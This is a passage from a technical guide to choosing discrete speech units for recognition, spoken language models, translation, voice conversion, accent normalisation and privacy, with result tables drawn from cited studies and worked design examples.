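Onda and colleagues also trained language models on each set of units, and one result contradicts the others. In the speaker consistency test, a language model is correct if it gives a higher probability to a recording with one voice throughout than to one in which the voice changes partway. Random guessing would be correct half the time. The sentiment test is the same, except that the emotion changes instead of the voice.

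| Units | Speaker consistency (%) | Sentiment consistency (%) | Real or invented word (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, ordinary k-means | 86.0 | 80.5 | 68.6 |
| Recognition only (α = 0) | 61.0 | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| Phonological Tokenizer (α = 0.1) | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| Resynthesis only (α = 1) | 79.5 | 62.5 | 56.9 |
| WavTokenizer | 74.0 | 66.0 | 52.5 |

The model trained on ordinary WavLM units detected changes of speaker best, ahead of the model trained on codec tokens, even though a probe identified far more speakers from the codec tokens (82.7% versus 27.7%). The researchers note that the WavLM scores contradict the results of their emotion and speaker probes but offer no explanation.

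Part of the answer may be that the codec's language model, which was barely better than chance at recognising real words, failed to use speaker information that its tokens contained. The ordinary units also keep some speaker information, since 27.7% of the speakers in VoxCeleb1 could be identified from them, hundreds of times more than by guessing.

That doesn't explain why training for recognition cut speaker consistency from 86% to 61% when it lowered speaker identification by only 7 points. The language model may instead be detecting the join. Each WavLM vector depends on the surrounding speech, so an abrupt change of voice or emotion might produce an unusual sequence of units near the join, which the language model would give a low probability without representing either voice. This would also explain the high sentiment score. Extracting units from the two halves of each recording separately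 and then joining the strings would test this. If the score stayed near 86%, the units themselves would have to carry information about the change of voice.

Whatever the cause of a low speaker-probe score, a language model trained on the units may still be sensitive to the speaker.

### Checks to rerun after a change

Retraining or reclustering changes what every unit number refers to, so old probes and vocoders are useless with the new units. The developer has to train new ones and repeat the tests for content, speaker and prosody, including those for properties that the change wasn't meant to affect. Some checks are specific to the remedies in this section:

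- Keep the codebook size and bitrate the same before and after. If the change adds a stream, count its bits.
- Count how many units the new codebook really uses. A method that maps many different sounds to one unit will look robust to noise and to changes of voice.
- Test with real speakers and recording conditions, as well as the artificial alterations used in training.
- Run the speaker probe on all the streams together, because pitch or style tokens may reveal a voice that the units hide.
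- Include another language or accent if the system will encounter one. The cost of soft units looked small until van Niekerk and colleagues tried French.

An improvement may come from the added layers rather than the new information. Moon and Brenner (2026), in *Does a Prosody-Trained Representation Help Beyond Trainable Fusion?*, added a prosody input to a speech recogniser built on frozen HuBERT features. For comparison, they trained an identical recogniser whose prosody input was always zero. On three collections of spontaneous English speech, the added layers lowered the word error rate by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points even with the zero input. Real prosody changed the error rate by at most a further 0.1 points.

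The recogniser did use prosody when given it, since substituting the prosody of a different recording raised the error rate by 0.4 to 1.1 points. This kind of test can show that a system depends on a stream, but showing that the stream made the system better requires a control trained without that information.

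## Choosing units for a downstream system

The right units depend on the system's task. A dictation program can discard the Glaswegian woman's voice and intonation without harm, but a voice converter needs to keep her intonation because it conveys her correction of "ten" to "nine". The table lists what each of the main uses requires and which test to use when choosing between two sets of units.

| Use | Must survive | Must go | Deciding test |
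|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Speech sounds, and tone where the language has it | Nothing, though losing noise and voice can help | Word or character error rate on the intended speakers |
| Spoken language model | Words, emotion, emphasis | Variation that makes units hard to predict | Whether the reply changes when only the delivery changes |
| Speech translation and synthesis | Words, tone, emphasis | The source voice, if the output has another | Which word, and which emphasis, listeners hear |
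| Voice conversion | Words, timing, melody | The source voice | Similarity of the output to the source speaker |
| Accent normalisation | Words, voice | The source accent | Listeners' accent ratings together with word error rate |
| Anonymisation | Words | Voice, accent, habits of timing | Equal error rate of an attacker trained on the released data |

### Speech recognition

A recogniser can also work from continuous features, so a developer should first find out how using units would affect its error rate. *Exploring Speech Recognition, Translation, and Understanding with Discrete Speech Units* (Chang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares units with the continuous features behind them and with filterbanks on 12 collections of speech. Its English units come from clustering layer 21 of WavLM Large, its Mandarin units from a HuBERT trained on Chinese, and its French units from a multilingual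 model. The table gives error rates in per cent for five of the collections, using character error rates for Mandarin and the 143-language collection and word error rates for the rest.

| Test speech | Filterbanks | Units | Continuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks, harder set, 100 hours of training | 17.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| English in noise | 17.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Mandarin | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
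| French | 14.6 | 23.5 | 15.0 |
| 143 languages, one hour each | 59.6 | 44.8 | 21.8 |

On most of the 12 collections, units performed between continuous features and filterbanks. On French, however, the multilingual model's continuous features did no better than filterbanks, and its units did far worse. Checking the continuous features takes little time, and if they perform poorly, units from the same layer will almost certainly perform worse.

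The main gain from units is speed. An average LibriSpeech recording had 619 units, which deduplication cut to 435. Subword modelling, which gives each frequent sequence of units its own symbol, cut that to 247. Training on units took less than half as long as training on filterbanks.

Later results suggest that the choice of model matters more than the number of units, K, at least in noise. *Leveraging Soft Distributions of SSL-Derived Discrete Speech Tokens for Downstream Inference* reports word error rates on noisy speech of 59.0% for a recogniser using 1,024 HuBERT Large units and 20.4% for one using 1,024 WavLM Large units. Increasing the number of WavLM units from 128 to 4,096 lowered the rate only from 27.8% to 19.3%. WavLM probably does better because its training includes speech mixed with noise or a second voice.

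Adding streams can make recognition worse on some kinds of speech. When the recogniser used 4,096 units from each of four WavLM layers instead of one, it did slightly better on audiobooks, but its error rate rose from 19.3% to 21.1% on noisy speech and from 41.5% to 44.1% on English read by Japanese speakers.

Dysarthric speech, which results from weak or poorly controlled speech muscles, is a harder test. The table gives word error rates in per cent with 100 HuBERT units, from *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*. UASpeech contains single words, while TORGO also contains sentences.

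| Input | UASpeech | TORGO |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous features, fixed | 22.9 | 8.9 |
| K-means units | 24.3 | 9.7 |
| K-means units, deduplicated, with subwords | 25.0 | 11.8 |
| Units trained with the recogniser | 22.1 | 7.9 |
| Continuous features, trained with the recogniser | 21.0 | 7.4 |

As the paper stresses, its trained units beat continuous features, but only when those features are fixed. When HuBERT also learns from recognition errors in the continuous system, continuous features again do better. Training still cut the units' error rate from 63.0% to 55.9% for the UASpeech speakers who are hardest to understand.

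Deduplication and subwords don't seem worthwhile on a dataset as small as TORGO, where they saved about 20 minutes of computing but added 2.2 points to the error rate.

Developers should probably use continuous features for speech recognition when they can. If storage, training time or a language model's vocabulary requires discrete units, WavLM Large at layer 21 with 1,000 to 2,000 units is a sensible starting point for English. The test set should include the speakers the system is most likely to misrecognize, because an average over speakers who are easy to recognize would hide most of the difference between the rows above.

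### Spoken language models

A language model has to predict the units as well as read them, and every distinction in the codebook makes prediction harder. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* adapted small text models to units from the last layer of several speech models and recommends using at most 1,000 units. It measures prediction by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the next unit. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among K units gives ln K. The table shows the results with WavLM units for language models of two sizes.

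| K | Guessing (ln K) | 135 million parameters | 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 2.09 |
| 500 | 6.21 | 2.05 | 2.21 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 2.19 | 2.39 |
| 2,500 | 7.82 | 4.01 | 2.67 |
| 5,000 | 8.52 | 4.21 | 2.93 |

These losses are hard to compare across rows because a larger codebook makes prediction harder, and a useless codebook that gave every frame the same unit would have zero loss. Dividing by ln K, the loss from uniform guessing, crudely corrects for codebook size. For the larger model, the result is 43% at K = 125 and between 34% and 36% in every other row. The sharp jump at 2,500 units occurs only in the smaller model, which may not have had time to learn so many new symbols in 300 training steps.

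Tests of what the language model learned give better evidence for small codebooks. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of units, K, from 20 to 2,000. Scores on words and grammar became good once K exceeded the roughly 40 phonemes of English, then declined slowly as K grew further. The accuracy of a speaker probe rose with K across the whole range. A codebook of 100 to 500 units is reasonable for a model that needs little besides the words.

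The choice of layer is worth testing in the same way. *SpidR* (2025) trained a separate language model on 256 units from each intermediate layer of HuBERT and of its own model, then compared the language scores with the phonetic scores ABX and PNMI. This takes more computation than choosing the layer with the best phonetic score, but it directly measures the performance the developer wants.

Units chosen this way lose most emotion and emphasis, and by 2026 many systems used continuous vectors instead. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides speech language models into those that take discrete tokens as input, such as GLM-4-Voice, and those that take continuous vectors, such as Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni. On a test of emotion recognition, GLM-4-Voice scored 23.0% and Qwen2.5-Omni 54.8%. The two systems also differ in many other ways, so discrete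 tokens explain only part of that gap, if any.

Cui and colleagues' own system gives the language model a written transcript and one vector representing how the words were spoken. To produce the vector, they train Whisper to rebuild the spectrogram from its transcript and internal states, which forces those states to retain how the words sounded, and then average the states over the utterance. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.5% on emotion with this method.

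A single average can't indicate that "nine" was the stressed word. A version with a vector for every five text tokens could in principle, but Cui and colleagues didn't test emphasis. The vectors also reintroduce speaker information. A small probe identified speakers from them 88% of the time, compared with 61% from the original Whisper states.

Continuous input doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to the delivery, either. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh et al., 2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles. Linear probes on the upper layers of the audio encoders identified the style 82% to 85% of the time. But when the models were asked to describe the tone, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 53.7% of the time, Chroma 22.6% and Qwen2-Audio 19.7%, where chance was 14.3%. Chroma called "Go to hell!" angry in all seven styles, including whispering and laughing.

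The acceptance test for a dialogue system should therefore play the model the same sentence spoken in several ways and check whether its replies differ in the right way, because probing the input isn't enough to judge the system.

### Translation and speech synthesis

Speech-to-text translation is only slightly worse with discrete units than with continuous features. Chang and colleagues translated English talks into three languages and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Units scored 28.6 for German and 38.7 for French, compared with 29.7 and 40.2 for continuous features. Units also scored higher than filterbanks in all three languages.

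A text score doesn't measure expression, which matters when the output is speech. In the emphasis benchmark described earlier, speech rebuilt from HuBERT units alone kept less than half of the original's score, and adding pitch and duration raised it almost to the original's level. A translator that generates only deduplicated units leaves its vocoder to predict the timing and most of the intonation, which tends to produce the neutral delivery the vocoder learned. To convey emphasis, the translator also needs pitch and duration streams, or at least a marker on the emphasised word.

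The usual pitch measures help little in checking the result. Ulgen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis*, compared them with listeners' quality ratings of 200 synthesis systems. The correlation between a system's rating and how closely its F0 followed a reference recording was only 0.07. A sentence can have several good melodies, and a translation usually has no reference recording. F0 correlation makes more sense in voice conversion, where the output should follow one particular recording.

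Their replacement trains a network to predict pitch tokens from text and scores synthetic speech by how probable its tokens are. That raised the correlation to 0.25, which is still weak. A similar score based on HuBERT units measured intelligibility better than word error rate did, with a correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.62. This HuBERT-based score shouldn't be the only check on speech generated from HuBERT units, since it can't detect errors in what those units leave out, such as much of lexical tone.

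### Voice conversion and accent normalisation

If units encode too much besides content, a voice converter's output keeps some of the source speaker's voice or accent, and listeners hear it. In a speech recogniser, the harm often goes unnoticed.

An accent normaliser makes non-native speech sound native while keeping the speaker's voice. In *Accent Normalization Using Self-Supervised Discrete Tokens with Non-Parallel Data*, Bai, Inoue and colleagues (2025) clustered the outputs of layer 17 of HuBERT Large into 1,000 units. One network converts the speaker's units into those a native speaker would produce, and a synthesiser then generates speech from them in the original voice.

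A recogniser trained only on native speech got 15.9% of the words wrong on the original recordings and 18.8% on speech rebuilt from the units without the rewriting step. The units had kept the accent and lost some clarity. With rewriting, listeners' accent ratings fell from 46 to 26 out of 100, but the error rate was still 16.3%. Hindi-accented speech fared badly, probably because the units didn't capture sounds such as retroflex consonants, which speakers make with the tongue curled back.

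For the next version, described in *TokAN*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared tokenisers before building the rest of the system. They rebuilt mostly non-native speech from each set of units and ran the same kind of recogniser on the result. They chose layer 22 of WavLM Large with 1,024 units, from a quantiser trained together with the synthesiser and a recogniser. Each of the other rows in the table changes this setup as described.

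| Units | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original recordings | 19.8 |
| Chosen units | 17.5 |
| 256 units | 18.0 |
| 4,096 units | 18.3 |
| WavLM layer 17 | 18.7 |
| HuBERT layer 22 | 19.0 |
| HuBERT layer 17 | 21.3 |
| K-means, with the synthesiser trained separately | 19.6 |

K matters least within this range. The error rate can fall below that of the original recordings because the units shift non-native sounds towards native ones, so units score better on this test when they discard accent. That makes the test a poor way to choose a layer for anyone who wants to keep the Scottish r.

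The finished system had a word error rate of 9.2% and an accent rating of 22, compared with 15.8% and 47 for the original test recordings. Vevo, whose content codebook has 32 entries, had an error rate of 28.9% on the same speech. Vevo's error rate on native American speakers was only 6.0%, so a test on native speech would have missed most of the problem.

An automatic accent score would have missed it too, and the listeners' ratings are much better evidence. An accent classifier gave Vevo's output a 95.5% probability of being native, while listeners rated its accent at 41. The classifier gave TokAN's output 99.1%, but TokAN's developers had used that classifier's output as a reward in training.

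Removing the accent also removes some of the speaker's identity. *Controllable Accent Normalization via Discrete Diffusion* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets the user decide how many of the original units to keep, starting with those a native speaker would probably share.

| Original units kept | Accent rating (0 to 100) | Similarity to the speaker (−1 to 1) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
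| All | 38 | 0.21 | 14.9 |
| Those most likely to be native | 31 | 0.10 | 12.5 |
| None | 28 | −0.02 | 10.6 |

Listeners rated both accent and speaker similarity, and they evidently treat accent as part of who is speaking. A developer therefore can't expect the same setting to minimise accent and maximise similarity.

### Privacy

Replacing recordings with units does not anonymise the speakers. Speaker verifiers trained directly on HuBERT units do far better than chance, and having several sentences from the same person makes verification easier. Converting every voice to the same new one hides more of the speaker's identity from a listener, but anyone who obtains the stored units can try to recognise the speaker from those instead.

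The units may also reveal a person's health. The dysarthria study had to add a training penalty because a speaker's units varied with the severity of the impairment. Before the penalty was added, plots of individual phonemes showed speakers with mild and severe dysarthria in separate groups.

Using fewer units, deduplicating them and leaving out pitch all reduce the risk of revealing the speaker, but they also lose some content or expression. If the system needs only the words, a transcript is safer. In the resynthesis tests, phone labels with timings hid the speaker better than k-means units did. Plain text removes the timings too, although word choice can still identify some people.

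The acceptance test needs to assume an attacker who knows the system. It should use one speaker verifier trained on the units and another trained on the converted audio, both with data processed the same way as the release. Each should receive as many sentences per person as a real attacker could collect. The results should cover the most recognisable speakers as well as the average. A third verifier, trained only on transcripts, shows how much of the risk comes from the words.

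### Worked choice: an English voice converter

For a company that wants to give callers a new voice while keeping their words, timing and emphasis, *Leveraging Soft Distributions of SSL-Derived Discrete Speech Tokens for Downstream Inference* provides the closest measurements. Its vocoder was trained on LJSpeech, which has a single female speaker, and the test input came from TIMIT. All rows use layer 21 of WavLM Large.

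| Input to the vocoder | Word error rate (%) | F0 correlation with source | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 128 | 21.2 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| K = 1,024 | 7.6 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| K = 4,096 | 6.7 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| K = 1,024, soft at inference | 6.1 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| K = 4,096, soft at inference | 5.1 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Continuous features | 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

With 128 units, one word in five is wrong, which rules them out. Continuous features preserve the words best, but the output sounds least like the target speaker. Of the two soft versions, the one with 4,096 units makes one fewer error per hundred words, while the one with 1,024 scores slightly better on voice and melody. The 1,024-unit version is the better choice here, mainly because larger codebooks tend to keep more of the original speaker's voice, which a test with a one-voice vocoder can miss. If the company sends only integers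 over the network, it has to use ordinary assignment and accept a word error rate of about 7.6%.

**Extra streams.** No row follows the source melody well, not even the continuous one, so changing K won't fix it. The converter needs the full string with its repeats, plus an F0 stream. Raw F0 would bring back the caller's typical pitch, so the system should shift it:

$$\log f' = \log f - \mu_{\text{source}} + \mu_{\text{target}}$$

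Here μ is a speaker's average log F0. If the Glaswegian woman averages 200 hertz and says "nine" at 260 hertz, her pitch on that word is 1.3 times her average. If the target speaker is a man who averages 110 hertz, the word comes out at 143 hertz, which is the same relative rise at his lower pitch.

The experiment used clusters fitted on 30 hours of LibriSpeech. Telephone calls are noisier and livelier, so the company should include recordings of real calls in the clustering data and rerun the comparison.

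**Acceptance test.** The company should train the vocoder on many voices and convert callers it has never encountered. These limits are a matter of judgement, but the earlier results make them attainable:

- The word error rate is below 7% on read sentences, and two recognisers rank the candidate systems in the same order.
- A verifier finds the output hardly more similar to the caller than two unrelated people are to each other. K-means units leaked a little of the source voice in the *Vevo* experiment, so this check may well fail at first.
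- The emphasis score is at least 80%. Units with F0 and duration reached 88% in the emphasis benchmark.
- Listeners who know the callers can't pick them out.

### Worked choice: a translator that speaks Mandarin

A system that translates English into spoken Mandarin has to generate units that distinguish tones, or its vocoder may produce "horse" (mǎ) instead of "mother" (mā). The English input can be continuous WavLM features, since nothing requires it to be discrete.

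**Model and training.** The Mandarin units should come from a model trained on Mandarin. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the character error rate was 18.2% with k-means units from such a model, 12.9% with units trained on tone-marked phones and 6.5% on the original recordings. If errors were independent, 13%, 25% and 51% of ten-character sentences, respectively, would contain no errors (0.818¹⁰, 0.871¹⁰ and 0.935¹⁰). Errors cluster in practice, so the true shares are probably higher, but the gap between the two kinds of unit is large enough to justify labelling about ten hours of speech.

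About 1,000 units is a reasonable start. In Osakuade and King's k-means experiments, going from 500 to 1,000 units improved the tone score more than going from 1,000 to 5,000 did, and each added unit is one more the translator has to learn to generate. The k-means results may not carry over exactly to trained units. The layer should be the one whose units let a probe recover tone best, regardless of how well the probe recovers phones.

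If no labelled speech is available, a system can fall back on k-means units with an F0 stream. This is riskier in translation than in voice conversion, because a translation system has to predict F0 itself and a wrong contour can produce the wrong tone. If possible, the units should encode tone, with separate pitch and duration streams for emphasis and mood.

As an acceptance test, the developer should have the output transcribed in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Mandarin, and count errors with and without tone marks. If the system says "māma mǎ mǎ" instead of "māma mà mǎ" ("Mum scolds the horse"), the syllable error rate is zero without tone marks and one in four with them. The difference between the two rates measures tone errors and should be only slightly larger than for human recordings. The reference transcript must mark tones as they are spoken, so that "nǐ hǎo" with a rising first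 syllable counts as correct.

A recogniser may guess the right character from the rest of the sentence even when the tone is wrong, so native listeners should also identify single words that differ only in tone. A separate test should check whether emphasis falls on the same word in Mandarin as in English.

Continuous features are again the safer input for a system that translates Mandarin speech. In Chang and colleagues' Mandarin recognition tests, they beat both discrete units and filterbanks with each of two recognisers. The units had a higher error rate than filterbanks with the main recogniser (4.9% compared with 4.5%) but a lower one with a simpler recogniser (5.5% compared with 6.2%), so it isn't clear that lost tone caused the worse result.

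### Common mistakes

- **Copying the layer and K from another task or model.** Layer 22 was the best WavLM layer tested for TokAN. The same layer of wav2vec 2.0 gave a word error rate of 87.9%, compared with 22.3% for layer 17. Chang and colleagues reused their recognition layer to classify the intent of spoken commands, and their units were right 80.8% of the time, while filterbanks reached 86.3%.
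- **Testing only word error rate.** In the voice converter, going from 1,024 to 4,096 ordinary units reduced the word errors, but the output followed the speaker's melody less closely.
- **Clustering on neutral read speech and deploying on expressive speech.** K-means places its centroids where its training data lie. When the language-model study tested on audiobooks, clusters fitted on audiobooks gave a loss of 2.62 and clusters fitted on more varied recordings gave 2.74 to 3.07. The study didn't run the reverse test, on expressive speech, but the emotional recordings in Onda and colleagues' experiments did make units more sensitive to pitch.
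- **Choosing units by a score that rewards the wrong loss.** A low error rate on non-native speech may mean that the units have erased the accent, and a low language-model loss may mean only that the codebook is small.
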